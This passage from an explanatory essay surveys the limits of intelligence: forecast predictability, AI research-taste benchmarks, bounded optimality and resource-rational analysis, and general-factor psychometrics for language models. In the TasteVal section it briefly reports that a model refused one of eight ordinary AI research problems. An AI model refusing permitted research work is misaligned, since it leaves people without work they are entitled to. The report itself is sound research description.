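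Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, a neural network that Google DeepMind trained on the weather from 1979 to 2015. They ran forecasts from 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, and compared each forecast with a record of the actual weather. For each one, they calculated how every number in the starting state had contributed to the error, adjusted those numbers slightly, and ran the forecast again. After hundreds of repetitions, they had a starting state that led to a much better forecast, although on average the changes were no bigger than the usual uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere.

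Ten days ahead, the new forecasts had 86% less squared error than the originals, and even the least successful case had 77% less. The 86% reduction means that the typical error fell by about 63%. The researchers repeated 61 of the cases with more precise arithmetic and up to 32 days of weather. On average, these forecasts were as accurate after 15 days as the originals were after five. By a common standard, they remained useful for 27.5 days, and they showed some detectable skill for 33.

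The method used the later weather to find the starting state, so these were not ordinary forecasts. Its success shows that GraphCast can follow the real weather for about a month from some starting state, but not how anyone could find that state in time. The average correction over all cases could be added to a new starting state without knowing the later weather, but this reduced the error by only 1–2%.

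It was also unclear what the method had corrected. If the new starting states were closer to the truth, they should have helped other models too. Vonich and Hakim tried them in Pangu-Weather, which has a different design. Four days ahead, where the benefit was largest, its squared error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could not use all the adjusted data, which may explain part of the gap. The rest of the gap suggests that many of the adjustments compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

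Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, investigated this by adjusting GraphCast while leaving the starting state unchanged. They fitted a separate correction for each of 36 dates in 2017. A correction with about 90,000 adjustable numbers, 0.25% as many as GraphCast has, reduced the ten-day forecast error by 86%, about as much as changing the starting state did. We therefore cannot tell from an improved forecast whether the original error came from the data or the model.

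In another experiment, they accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts. The new starting states' benefit to GraphCast then dropped from 79% to 31%, while their benefit to Pangu-Weather rose from 14% to 21%. Changes that pass this test are more likely to be real corrections, though the two models may share some faults.

Vonich and Hakim now write that these results make their earlier reading of the 30-day forecasts less certain, because they can't separate meaningful correction from fitting to one particular stretch of weather. The two-week limit may still be too low, but their work has not refuted it. Their work also doesn't show reasoning replacing information, because the method added as much as a month of future weather to the data.

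### Forecasting lives and world events

No known equations describe people's lives, so researchers have to measure directly how predictable those lives are. In 2020, Matthew Salganik and colleagues described the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for 15-year-olds and their households, such as school grades, eviction and material hardship. The teams could use any method, and their data covered 4,242 families from the child's birth to age nine, with almost 13,000 variables.

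The organisers scored the entries on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone. The best entries scored about 0.2 for hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple statistical model with only four variables did nearly as well. The size of the errors depended much more on the family than on the method, which suggests that the teams' poor results were not due to a lack of ingenuity.

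Ian Lundberg and colleagues followed this up in 2024 by interviewing 40 of the families. They concluded that researchers should expect many life outcomes to be unpredictable, even with complex algorithms and large datasets. They attribute some of the error to events and circumstances missing from the data, and some to having too few examples to learn the right pattern. Better reasoning can reduce only the second kind. The challenge took place before today's AI, which might get more out of the same records but could not recover an event that happened after the last survey.

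Forecasts of world events are a better test of judgement, because forecasters can look for new information. ForecastBench, an ongoing benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI models with superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

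In October 2025, the institute scored the superforecasters at 0.081 and the best AI model at 0.101. Extending the trend, the institute projected that AI would match the superforecasters around November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028.

No forecaster can expect a squared-error score of zero when the available evidence leaves the outcome uncertain. If all the evidence available today gives an event a 70% chance, the best possible forecaster will say 70% and score 0.3² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. The average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A more intelligent forecaster could improve on this average only by finding evidence that others had missed.

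### Choosing better experiments

An investigator who can run experiments can collect the missing information, and intelligence helps them learn more from each experiment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. The person or model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent, the same for every participant, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one powerful chip. The study included 24 human experts, with at least two per problem.

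The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best human attempt on each problem, equivalent to doing 40 hours of experiments in about 17. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were only eight problems. Opus 5.5 refused one of them, but excluding that problem for everyone hardly changed the result.

A quick and reliable score was available after every experiment, which is an unusual advantage. Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of the problems, so that the models had to find their own ways to measure progress. The efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the expert level to 0.54 times. The drop was not statistically significant, and the experts used for comparison had worked with the score. But a drop is what one would expect if some of the models' efficiency came from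 good feedback.

Predicting an experiment's result can make it unnecessary to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this too, by asking models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from descriptions and from earlier results in the same series. They measured each error relative to the usual change from one experiment to the next. Guessing that the last score would repeat gave an average error of 0.608. Even a perfect forecaster would have had an error of at least 0.211, because the same experiment gives slightly different results each time. The best models' error was about halfway between these figures, so they could skip some experiments, but not most.

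The human experts still had some strengths. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest of them began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. The researchers classified 540 final solutions by models and found no component that was new to the literature, and the experts' solutions contained none either.

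TasteVal leaves out the choice of which problem to work on. Anthropic tested a related skill with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, scoring a model by how often it preferred the same proposal as experienced researchers. Other researchers would agree with those preferences only an estimated 77% of the time. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by AI models, based on the literature up to 2025, with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of that research but did much worse at matching its concrete approaches. Both tests reward agreement with people, so a good idea that nobody else had would score badly.

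*Research is exploration* argues that researchers learn to judge which experiments are likely to be informative by observing past experiments, their own or other people's. As a field moves on, its experiments become less like the ones they learned from, and their judgement becomes less reliable. If so, even a system with excellent judgement would need a steady supply of new results for its judgement to stay reliable.

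### The returns to intelligence

Economists ask how much one more worker or machine adds to production when everything else stays the same. For example, an air force with no spare planes gains little from hiring more pilots. In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggests thinking about the limits of intelligence in the same way, by asking how much extra intelligence would help with a given task, and how soon.

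Two of the limits on Amodei's list concern information. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too little data to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that a superintelligence would do much better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. He also thinks that even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people and computers can now. The other limits are the speed of the outside world, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Genewein and colleagues give a similar list and note that an experiment on something too complex to simulate accurately, such as a living organism or an economy, has to run in real time.

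Amodei nevertheless expects large gains in biology. He estimates that more than half of all progress in the field comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, and that more and better researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. His main evidence is that many past discoveries could have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could be used to edit genes. They already had the key information, so better reasoning might have saved much of that time.

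This is good evidence that unused information exists, but weaker evidence for a factor of ten. Clues that led to great discoveries are easy to recognise afterwards, and people forget the ones that led nowhere. Someone looking at the bacteria in the 1980s would have had to pick this clue out from all the others, and then test the idea in living cells.

Critics say Amodei gives the limits on progress either too little weight or too much. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) predicts slower progress than he does, because human failings, institutions and laws will hold it back more than he allows. A critic on LessWrong doubts that anyone can be confident that most of the bottlenecks are unavoidable. Amodei partly agrees, since he expects intelligence to make it possible to get around many limits over time. For example, researchers might replace slow animal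 experiments with tests on cells, which would still collect new information, but faster.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that reasoning has a further limit in open-ended situations, where no list of possible events is complete. An agent that tried to examine every sequence of events would never finish. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves per turn and 60 turns, has some 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences. Outside games, solving one problem can also create another. A factory owner who replaces wood with metal to keep out termites has to worry about rust, and replacing the metal with concrete creates a risk of decay.

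As with 3-SAT, extra computing power brings sharply diminishing returns in such a search. With 30 options at each step, a computer that is a thousand times faster can look only two steps further ahead, and one that is a million times faster only four. Measurements of a chaotic system follow the same pattern, but there the shortage is of data rather than computation.

This argument rules out finding the best plan by checking every possibility, but good chess programs beat the best human players without doing that. Heylighen accepts that agents can avoid the explosion of possibilities by considering only what is relevant, and thinks that language models do this by following patterns in the text they have learned from. How well they select what is relevant therefore depends on a record of what people have already seen and tried. Their selection should be least reliable in situations unlike anything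 in that record, where an agent would have to make its own observations to learn what matters.

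## What does it mean to think well with limited time and memory?

An agent that cannot examine every possibility needs a way to decide which ones to examine and when to stop. Economists long avoided this problem by assuming that people know their options, can rank every outcome, and can calculate which option is best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon proposed replacing this "economic man" with a chooser who has only the information and computing power that real people have.

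### Taking the first good option

Simon's chooser satisfices, which means it looks at options one at a time and takes the first that reaches its aspiration level, the least it will accept. This level rises if good options are easy to find and falls if they are hard to find. Simon tried a similar approach on two chess positions. Eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ sequences, but he had to examine fewer than 100 because he looked for a clearly winning line instead of the best one.

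Simon's main example is a person selling a house who regards any price of $15,000 or more as acceptable. He answered the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000 by noting that offers often arrive one after another, and the seller has to accept or refuse each one before seeing the next. In that case, the best acceptance price for any day is the average amount the seller can expect if they refuse that day's offers and choose well from then on.

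Suppose a seller receives one offer on each of three days, every price between $10,000 and $20,000 is equally likely, and the seller must take the last offer if they refused the others. The last offer averages $15,000, so on the second day the seller should accept anything above that. A seller who refuses the first offer can therefore expect ½ × $17,500 + ½ × $15,000 = $16,250, so on the first day they should accept anything above that amount. This plan brings in $16,953 on average. A seller who holds out for $15,000 on the first two days averages $16,875, only $78 less, but one who holds out for $19,000 on those days averages $15,855.

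Satisficing can therefore come very close to the optimum if the aspiration level is sensible. But to calculate the best level, a seller needs almost complete knowledge of future offers, which Simon thought people rarely have. He expected a real seller to start with a high price, watch the offers, and adjust the price.

### Deciding how long to decide

The statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1971 that an agent could take into account the time and effort that thinking requires. He defined a second type of rationality as maximising expected utility after allowing for that time and effort. For example, a chess player with three minutes left has to weigh finding a better move now against having less time for later moves.

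Deciding how long to think also takes time, so an agent should first decide how long to spend on that decision, and so on without end. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, point out the paradox that an agent with limited resources would have to solve a harder problem than one with unlimited resources, because it would have to find the best choice while also allowing for its own limits.

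One way to end the regress is to use a rule of thumb for the second question. The economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson suggested that people weigh the time and effort each mental step takes against its immediate benefit and ignore the steps that might follow. This rule takes little computation, but it undervalues any step that becomes useful only in combination with later ones.

### The best program for a given machine

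In 1995, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, ended the regress by changing the question. They ask which program the agent should run, instead of what it should do or think about at each moment. A program is bounded-optimal if it is

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that the machine M can run

Here E is a set of environments, each with a probability, and V(l, M, E) is the average value that M achieves in them when it runs l. This value includes the consequences of any delay.

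A standard that requires the best act in every situation ignores the machine's limits, and no program can meet it. A program that always finds the best chess move, for example, might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose every game on time. Bounded optimality requires only a program that scores as well as any other the machine can run, and such a program always exists. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold at most 2^(2²⁶) different programs, so at least one of them must score as well as any other. Blum's theorem that some problems have no fastest program doesn't rule this out, because the set of programs here is finite.

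The best program may still play a bad move in a particular game, since the extra analysis needed to avoid it could do more harm in other games. The definition is useful mainly when the program must handle many situations, since for a single known position the best program just prints the right move.

### Sorting the mail

Russell and Subramanian apply their definition to a machine that reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. The machine does not know when the next letter will arrive, and when one does, it has to sort the current letter using the best reading it has finished so far.

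A small example has three routines that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. We can treat quality as the probability of a correct reading, and score 0 if no routine has finished. Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 10 seconds. The 5-second routine finishes in time for half the letters, so it scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running the 2-second routine and then the 5-second one also scores 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The table adds a faster machine and a different pattern of arrivals.

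| Program | Next letter at any time up to 10 s | Same arrivals, machine twice as fast | Next letter after 3 s or 10 s, equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-second routine | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 5-second routine | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 7-second routine | 0.21 | 0.455 | 0.35 |
| 2-second, then 5-second | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.35 |
| 2-second, then 7-second | 0.21 | 0.455 | 0.45 |

The 5-second routine is among the best programs in the first case, but not in the other two. In the third, a quick reading followed by a careful one beats any routine used alone, because it has an answer ready whenever the next letter comes.

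Russell and Subramanian also simulated a mail sorter with 40 neural networks of different speeds. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks performed about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. This advantage grew as arrival times became less predictable.

### Allowing for a constant factor

Strict bounded optimality is hard to prove for anything much more complicated than this. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a weaker, asymptotic version. A program meets it if there is a fixed number k such that, in all sufficiently complex environments, the program on a machine k times as fast does at least as well in the worst case as any other program on the original machine. The machine can have k times the memory instead of k times the speed. Like the usual theory of running times, this definition ignores small cases and constant factors.

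In return, one program can suit many deadlines. It runs the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on, until a signal to act arrives. To match a program that needs t seconds, it has to finish the run for the first deadline of at least t, which is less than 2t. All the runs up to that point take less than 4t in total, so a machine four times as fast is enough. Four is a small factor, but the definition would also allow k to be a billion. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with such a program unless k were enormous.

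### How many samples is a decision worth?

Psychologists have applied bounded optimality to people. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best heuristic as the one that maximises

E[u(result)] − E[cost]

among all the heuristics that a person's brain can run. The first term is the expected utility of the resulting decision. The second is the expected cost of the time and mental effort, which the person could have spent on something else. To use this method, researchers state the problem that people face, assume a set of mental operations with costs, and derive the best strategy. They then compare it with what people do, revise their assumptions if necessary, and repeat the process.

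Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) used this approach in *One and Done?* to explain a puzzling pattern. In one experiment they discuss, people guessed the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median guess was close to the best prediction from real baking times, but individual guesses varied about as much as real baking times do, as if each person had thought of only one or a few cakes. Statisticians call such imagined cases samples, and usually take hundreds or thousands of them.

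A simple game shows why so few simulations can be enough. In each round, the player chooses between two new options, one of which is right with probability 0.7. A right choice wins a point and a wrong one loses a point. Before choosing, the player can run simulations of the outcome, each of which takes one second and favours the better option with probability 0.7. The player then picks the option that most simulations favoured, and carrying out the choice takes three seconds.

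| Simulations per round | Chance of picking the better option | Points per round | Points per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.16 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 78% | 0.23 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 84% | 0.27 | 2.0 |
| 101 | almost 100% | 0.40 | 0.2 |

Running more simulations always improves the individual decision, but running only one earns the most per minute because it leaves time for more rounds. If carrying out a choice took 30 seconds, five simulations would earn about 50% more than one. Lieder and Griffiths similarly summarise the result by Vul and colleagues, saying that a single simulation is optimal when acting takes at most three times as long as simulating the action, and that higher stakes justify more simulations.

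In other experiments, people choose the better option more consistently when the payments are larger, as the model predicts. The model is less convincing when the bet is the same every round, because a player could remember which option is better and skip the simulation. People often fail to settle on the better option even then, so the explanation also has to assume that learning and using this fact takes effort.

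### Putting a price on information

Ortega and Braun use a more abstract measure of cost. Their agent starts with a habit p₀, which gives the probability of each action x before any deliberation, and ends with new probabilities p. The agent's choices maximise

Σ p(x) U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log(p(x) / p₀(x))

The first term is the expected utility. The second is a penalty for how far deliberation has moved the agent from its habit. A higher resource parameter β reduces this penalty per unit of information. The best probabilities are proportional to p₀(x) · e^(βU(x)).

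Suppose an agent habitually chooses equally often between two actions with utilities of 1 and 0. With β = 0, it keeps to this habit. With β = 1, it chooses the better action 73% of the time, and with β = 3, 95% of the time. As β grows without limit, the agent approaches perfect rationality. At β = 3, choosing the better action 95% of the time scores 0.785 after subtracting the penalty for departing from habit, while choosing it every time would score 0.769, because the last few percentage points would add more to the penalty than to the expected utility.

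Ortega and Braun avoid the regress because the agent does not calculate any of this. It searches at random until its resources run out, and an observer can use the formula to describe the resulting pattern of choices. They illustrate the trade-off with someone who draws numbered balls from an urn, returning each one, and keeps the highest number seen. Each further draw adds less on average than the last. In their example, with values from 1 to 10 and a penalty of 0.02 per draw, about 35 draws are best.

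Information in this sense does not measure computation. Deciding whether a 3-SAT formula has a solution takes an agent from a 50–50 guess to a definite answer, a gain of one bit, whether the formula has ten variables or ten million. Ortega and Braun's equation would assign both the same penalty at a given β, although the larger one could take far longer to decide. They leave the connection between this penalty and the running time or memory of real algorithms to future work.

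### Adapting without enough knowledge or resources

In a 2019 paper on how to define AI, the computer scientist Pei Wang defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. He means that the system has limited processing power, has to deal with new tasks at any time, and cannot rule out that experience will contradict what it believes.

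This definition and bounded optimality classify some simple machines differently. The noughts-and-crosses program with a stored reply to every position is bounded-optimal for that game. By Wang's definition it is not intelligent, because it already has every reply it needs and never adapts. AIXI does not qualify either, since it has unlimited computing power. An animal that learns slowly and makes many mistakes qualifies, even if a better program for its brain exists.

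Wang's definition explains why people hesitate to call a pocket calculator intelligent, however well it works. But the definition alone does not provide a score, so we cannot use it to decide which of two adaptive systems is more intelligent. François Chollet proposes one way to compare them, which is to measure how efficiently each system acquires new skills.

### Is everything optimal at some price?

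The most common objection to models of limited rationality is that they can be used to justify any behaviour. A diner who always orders the first dish on the menu is behaving optimally if we assume that reading the second line takes enough effort. Lieder and Griffiths accept that careless assumptions could make irrational behaviour look rational. Their own method increases this risk, because researchers who follow it revise their assumptions about effort when a prediction fails.

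They answer that mental limits are real properties of the brain, so researchers should measure them separately, for example with tests of processing speed or working memory. If researchers can't do this, they should judge a model by how well it predicts behaviour it was not designed to explain.

Some models have passed such a test. Lieder and colleagues wrote a program that derives the best strategy given how much effort each mental step takes. They applied it to choices between bets with hidden payoffs, which people could uncover one at a time. When the stakes were low and one outcome was much more probable than the others, the program produced a strategy that psychologists had not described before. The strategy is to check only the payoffs for the most probable outcome, and take the first bet whose payoff is high enough. A later experiment confirmed that people use this strategy in such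 cases.

The models can also show that people fall short of the best use of their limited time and memory. In studies of planning, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between the quality of decisions and the time they took, and their steps matched the optimal strategy about 55% of the time. In some tests of perception, such as judging which way most of a set of dots are moving, people collect more evidence than is worthwhile. A theory that could fit any behaviour would not reveal such shortfalls, but these results are only as reliable as the models' assumptions about how much weight to give time and mental effort. Lieder and Griffiths admit that researchers often have to estimate these weights from the same behaviour they are trying to explain, and that it is too early to know how close to optimal people are.

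### Who finds the best program?

Every machine has a best program, but finding it may be harder than any problem that program will ever solve. For example, an 8-megabyte computer has 2^(2²⁶) possible programs, too many for anyone to test.

Sometimes the structure of the problem shortens the search. With 40 mail-reading networks, about a trillion sequences remain after excluding those that a simple argument shows are unnecessary, but Russell and Subramanian found a method that needs only about a million steps. But John Binder showed that any method that learns about the deadlines only by looking up one probability at a time needs exponentially many lookups in the worst case.

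Defenders usually reply that the agent does not have to search for the best program itself. An engineer can spend a year improving a program that then makes a billion decisions, and Lieder and Griffiths argue that evolution and learning have already found good strategies for most of the choices people face. This stops the regress for the agent, but someone or something else still has to do the search. Engineers, evolution and learning are also limited, so they will usually find a good program rather than the best one. Lieder and Griffiths accept this and do not expect people's heuristics to be perfectly adapted.

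A program can be close to optimal even if the learning behind it is slightly inaccurate. Russell and Subramanian prove that if learning produces routines within 0.01 of the best available and estimates their quality to within 0.01, the resulting program will very probably be within 0.03 of the best one. This guarantee covers only simple sequences like the mail sorter's. For larger classes of programs, bounded optimality is clearly defined, but nobody knows how to achieve it or how to tell whether a program has achieved it.

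### Which machine, and which environments?

The best program depends on the choice of machine M and environment E, much as AIXI depends on its reference computer. But M is a physical object whose speed and memory an engineer can measure, while no measurement can determine the correct reference computer for a prior.

The boundary of the machine is less clear for people. Simon noted that part of the environment may lie inside the organism, since an organism's own limits constrain its choices just as the outside world does. A person's working memory could count as a fixed part of the machine, or as something that training might improve. Lieder and Griffiths treat such limits as fixed and recommend repeating the analysis if the limits change substantially.

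A strategy that evolution fitted to one way of life may do badly in another, and nobody has a full list of the situations that a person or a general AI system will face. Lieder and Griffiths therefore relax their standard to the best strategy given what experience and evolution have revealed about the environment. An agent can meet this standard and still fail badly when its surroundings change.

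Bounded optimality is also a poor measure of how capable a system is, because a powerful machine with a suboptimal program can outperform a weak machine with the best program it can run. In the mail-sorting table, the best program on the slow machine scores 0.25. The 5-second routine scores 0.375 on the fast machine, although it is not the best program for that machine.

### Specialists on small and large budgets

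Under bounded optimality, the best design for a machine with fixed resources can be either a specialist or a generalist. Suppose a machine will face 20 kinds of task equally often. A specialised routine takes one unit of memory and scores 0.9 on its own kind of task and 0 on the rest. A general learner takes six units and scores 0.6 on every kind. The table shows the machine's average score if it uses a specialised routine whenever it has one for the task.

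| Units of memory | Specialised routines only | General learner, with routines in the remaining space |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.225 | does not fit |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The smallest machine has no room for the general learner. On the middle one, the general learner is worth its space because it handles the many tasks that lack a specialized routine. The largest machine can store a specialized routine for every task, so it doesn't need the general learner. This last result depends on knowing all the tasks in advance. If 20 unforeseen kinds of task also came up as often as the known ones, the largest machine would average 0.45 with specialized routines alone and about 0.7 with the general learner and 14 routines.

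The argument that finite energy favours specialists therefore holds only for some budgets and some lists of tasks. Lieder and Griffiths add that a mind with a separate heuristic for every situation would also have to work out which one to use, an effort the table leaves out. They cite research suggesting that a few systems, some fast and error-prone and others slow and accurate, can be a good compromise.

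Specialists also become less worth building if the budget grows over time. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. Suppose a general system costs $64 per task, while a specialist that does the task equally well costs $1 per task and $1 million to build. The specialist pays for itself after about 16,000 tasks. After three years of fourfold declines, the general system costs $1 per task and the specialist less than 2 cents, so a specialist built then would take about a million tasks to pay for itself.

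In a contest, specialisation can still matter when computing gets cheaper. If a specialised chess program can examine 64 times as many positions as a general one for the same money, it keeps that advantage however far prices fall. Both sides also have a reason to spend the savings on looking further ahead. Genewein and colleagues expect lower costs to have a similar effect in cyber-defence, encouraging both attackers and defenders to use much more computing power.

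## Is there one general ability that carries over from task to task?

In the last example, we assumed that the general learner scored 0.6 on every kind of task, including those nobody had foreseen. Finding out whether real minds have an ability that carries over in this way requires measurement.

General capability is a system's tendency to do well across many unlike tasks. No single score captures it, and a system that lacks it can have the same average as one that has it, since scores of 100, 80 and 0 have the same mean as 60, 60 and 60. General capability is also separate from optimality. The unbeatable noughts-and-crosses program, for example, plays its one game optimally but can't do other tasks.

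A stronger claim is that a system does well on many tasks because of one underlying ability. For more than a century, psychologists have debated whether this is true of people, and researchers now apply the psychologists' methods to AI models too.

### Why people's test scores go together

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Psychologists measure this tendency with a correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) put the average correlation between a wide range of tests given to people at about 0.45 to 0.50.

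Spearman proposed that every score combines one general factor, which he called g, with something specific to the test. The weight of g in a test is the test's loading. If Spearman was right, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. Suppose the correlations are 0.56 between vocabulary and arithmetic, 0.48 between vocabulary and puzzles, and 0.42 between arithmetic and puzzles. The square of the vocabulary loading is then

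0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64

so the loading is 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for puzzles. A squared loading is the share of a test's variance (the spread in its scores) that g accounts for, which here is 64%, 49% and 36%, or about 50% on average. Real batteries contain more tests, and their correlations never fit exactly, so a computer looks for the loadings that fit best. In human samples, the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance.

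In 1916 Godfrey Thomson published a rival explanation, in which test scores correlate because the tests use some of the same small abilities. Suppose people have 100 small, independent abilities and no general one, and each test score is the sum of the abilities the test uses. Vocabulary uses a random 64 of them, arithmetic 49 and puzzles 36. Vocabulary and arithmetic will share about 31. Their correlation is the number they share divided by √(64 × 49), which is 56, so it comes to about 0.56. The correlation is 0.48 between vocabulary and puzzles, and 0.42 between arithmetic and puzzles.

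These are exactly the correlations in Spearman's case. A factor analysis would again give loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and a general factor that accounts for half the variance, although nothing in these people corresponds to that factor. Abilities that help each other develop would also produce positive correlations. For example, reading builds vocabulary, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier.

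*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes "psychometric g", a statistical regularity, from "psychological g", a single capacity that causes it. The evidence for the regularity is strong. Factors from independently built test batteries correlate above 0.95 with one another, and g predicts school results, job performance and health. But Thomson's account, in which each test draws on many small abilities, can also explain this, because two large batteries will draw on most of the same abilities. So g can be stable and useful for prediction without being a single capacity that causes the regularity.

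A general factor (g) also describes differences within a group, not the ability level of anyone in it. If everybody's arithmetic score fell by 20 points, every correlation would stay the same. Gignac and a colleague have argued that "artificial general intelligence" should refer to positive correlations between an AI system's abilities, because psychologists find g at all levels of human ability. By that definition, a group of weak chatbots could show general intelligence. The definition is consistent, but it differs from what most people mean by the term and does not describe general capability.

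### Treating AI models as test-takers

Ilić and Gignac looked for a general factor in language models. In March 2024 they downloaded the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They used 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. Scores on all the tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. They had expected four narrower factors beneath it, but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading.

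This factor is stronger than the human one, partly because some of the AI tests have thousands of questions and models do not get tired, so chance affects their scores less. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation was only 0.63. Another reason is that all 12 tests consisted of text, whereas human batteries include shapes and spatial puzzles. When Ilić and Gignac compared the models with people on verbal tests alone, where human correlations average 0.55 to 0.60, the gap shrank but did not disappear.

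Language models that do well on one task may tend to do well on others partly because of their size. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined this using scores on 19 reasoning and language tasks from a public leaderboard. The general factor had a correlation of 0.54 with a model's number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict. Size therefore explains some of the correlation between tasks, but what remains is about as high as the correlation between tests given to people.

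Kearns also reports that a standard factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors jointly explained, and regards it as mostly a stand-in for model size. The proposed replacement, which allows for size, has two large factors, with 41% and 36%. The dominant factor probably broke up because Kearns also stretched the differences between scores near the top and bottom of each test, not because of the allowance for size, since a version that only stretched the scores gave 41% and 37%. The number of abilities the models seem to have therefore depends on a technical choice about how to treat percentages. The *ADELE technical blog* describes a similar conflict between earlier studies, where one team found three factors and Ilić found one.

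### Is the general factor weakening?

Krakauer tracked the factor across 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Of these, 19 had complete results on five well-known benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Among those 19, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance accounted for 90% of it. This figure is inflated because newer models score higher across the benchmarks, and it fell to 77% when Krakauer subtracted the trend over time.

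On four of the benchmarks, the general factor's share was 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% among those from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to release models trained to reason at length before answering. Krakauer concludes that AI is spreading into more dimensions of ability rather than converging on one.

These data are weak evidence. Krakauer acknowledges that the 64% comes from only four models. Some of the benchmarks had also become so easy that the best models scored above 90%, and correlations weaken when scores bunch near the maximum, even if the underlying abilities have not changed.

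Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from the scores and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Arithmetic nearly guarantees this result, so it is little evidence of a trade-off between specialised abilities. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the factor, so the remainders of each model's five scores must add up to roughly zero, and a positive remainder on one benchmark must be offset by negative ones elsewhere. For five sets of numbers with equal spread that always sum to zero, the average correlation is exactly −0.25. But the arithmetic does not determine which benchmarks stay close together. Competition mathematics stayed close to graduate-level science, and school arithmetic to programming, which is some evidence of narrower abilities beneath the general one.

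### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Benchmarks go out of date quickly, so models from different years have often taken different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. Fewer than a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had a score. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and the research group Epoch AI, assumed that

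score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α says how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 that passes through ½ when C equals D. A computer then chose all the values of C, D and α that fitted the known scores best. GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 3, the formula would predict 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5.

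This method assumes that a single number can represent a model's capability, although Ho and colleagues write that it is "of course not the case" that one number captures everything. The formula still explained 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Capability also predicted how long a person would take to do the tasks that a model can complete, even though the researchers had not used those times to calculate it. It explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of that time, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks.

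The prediction errors had a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark.

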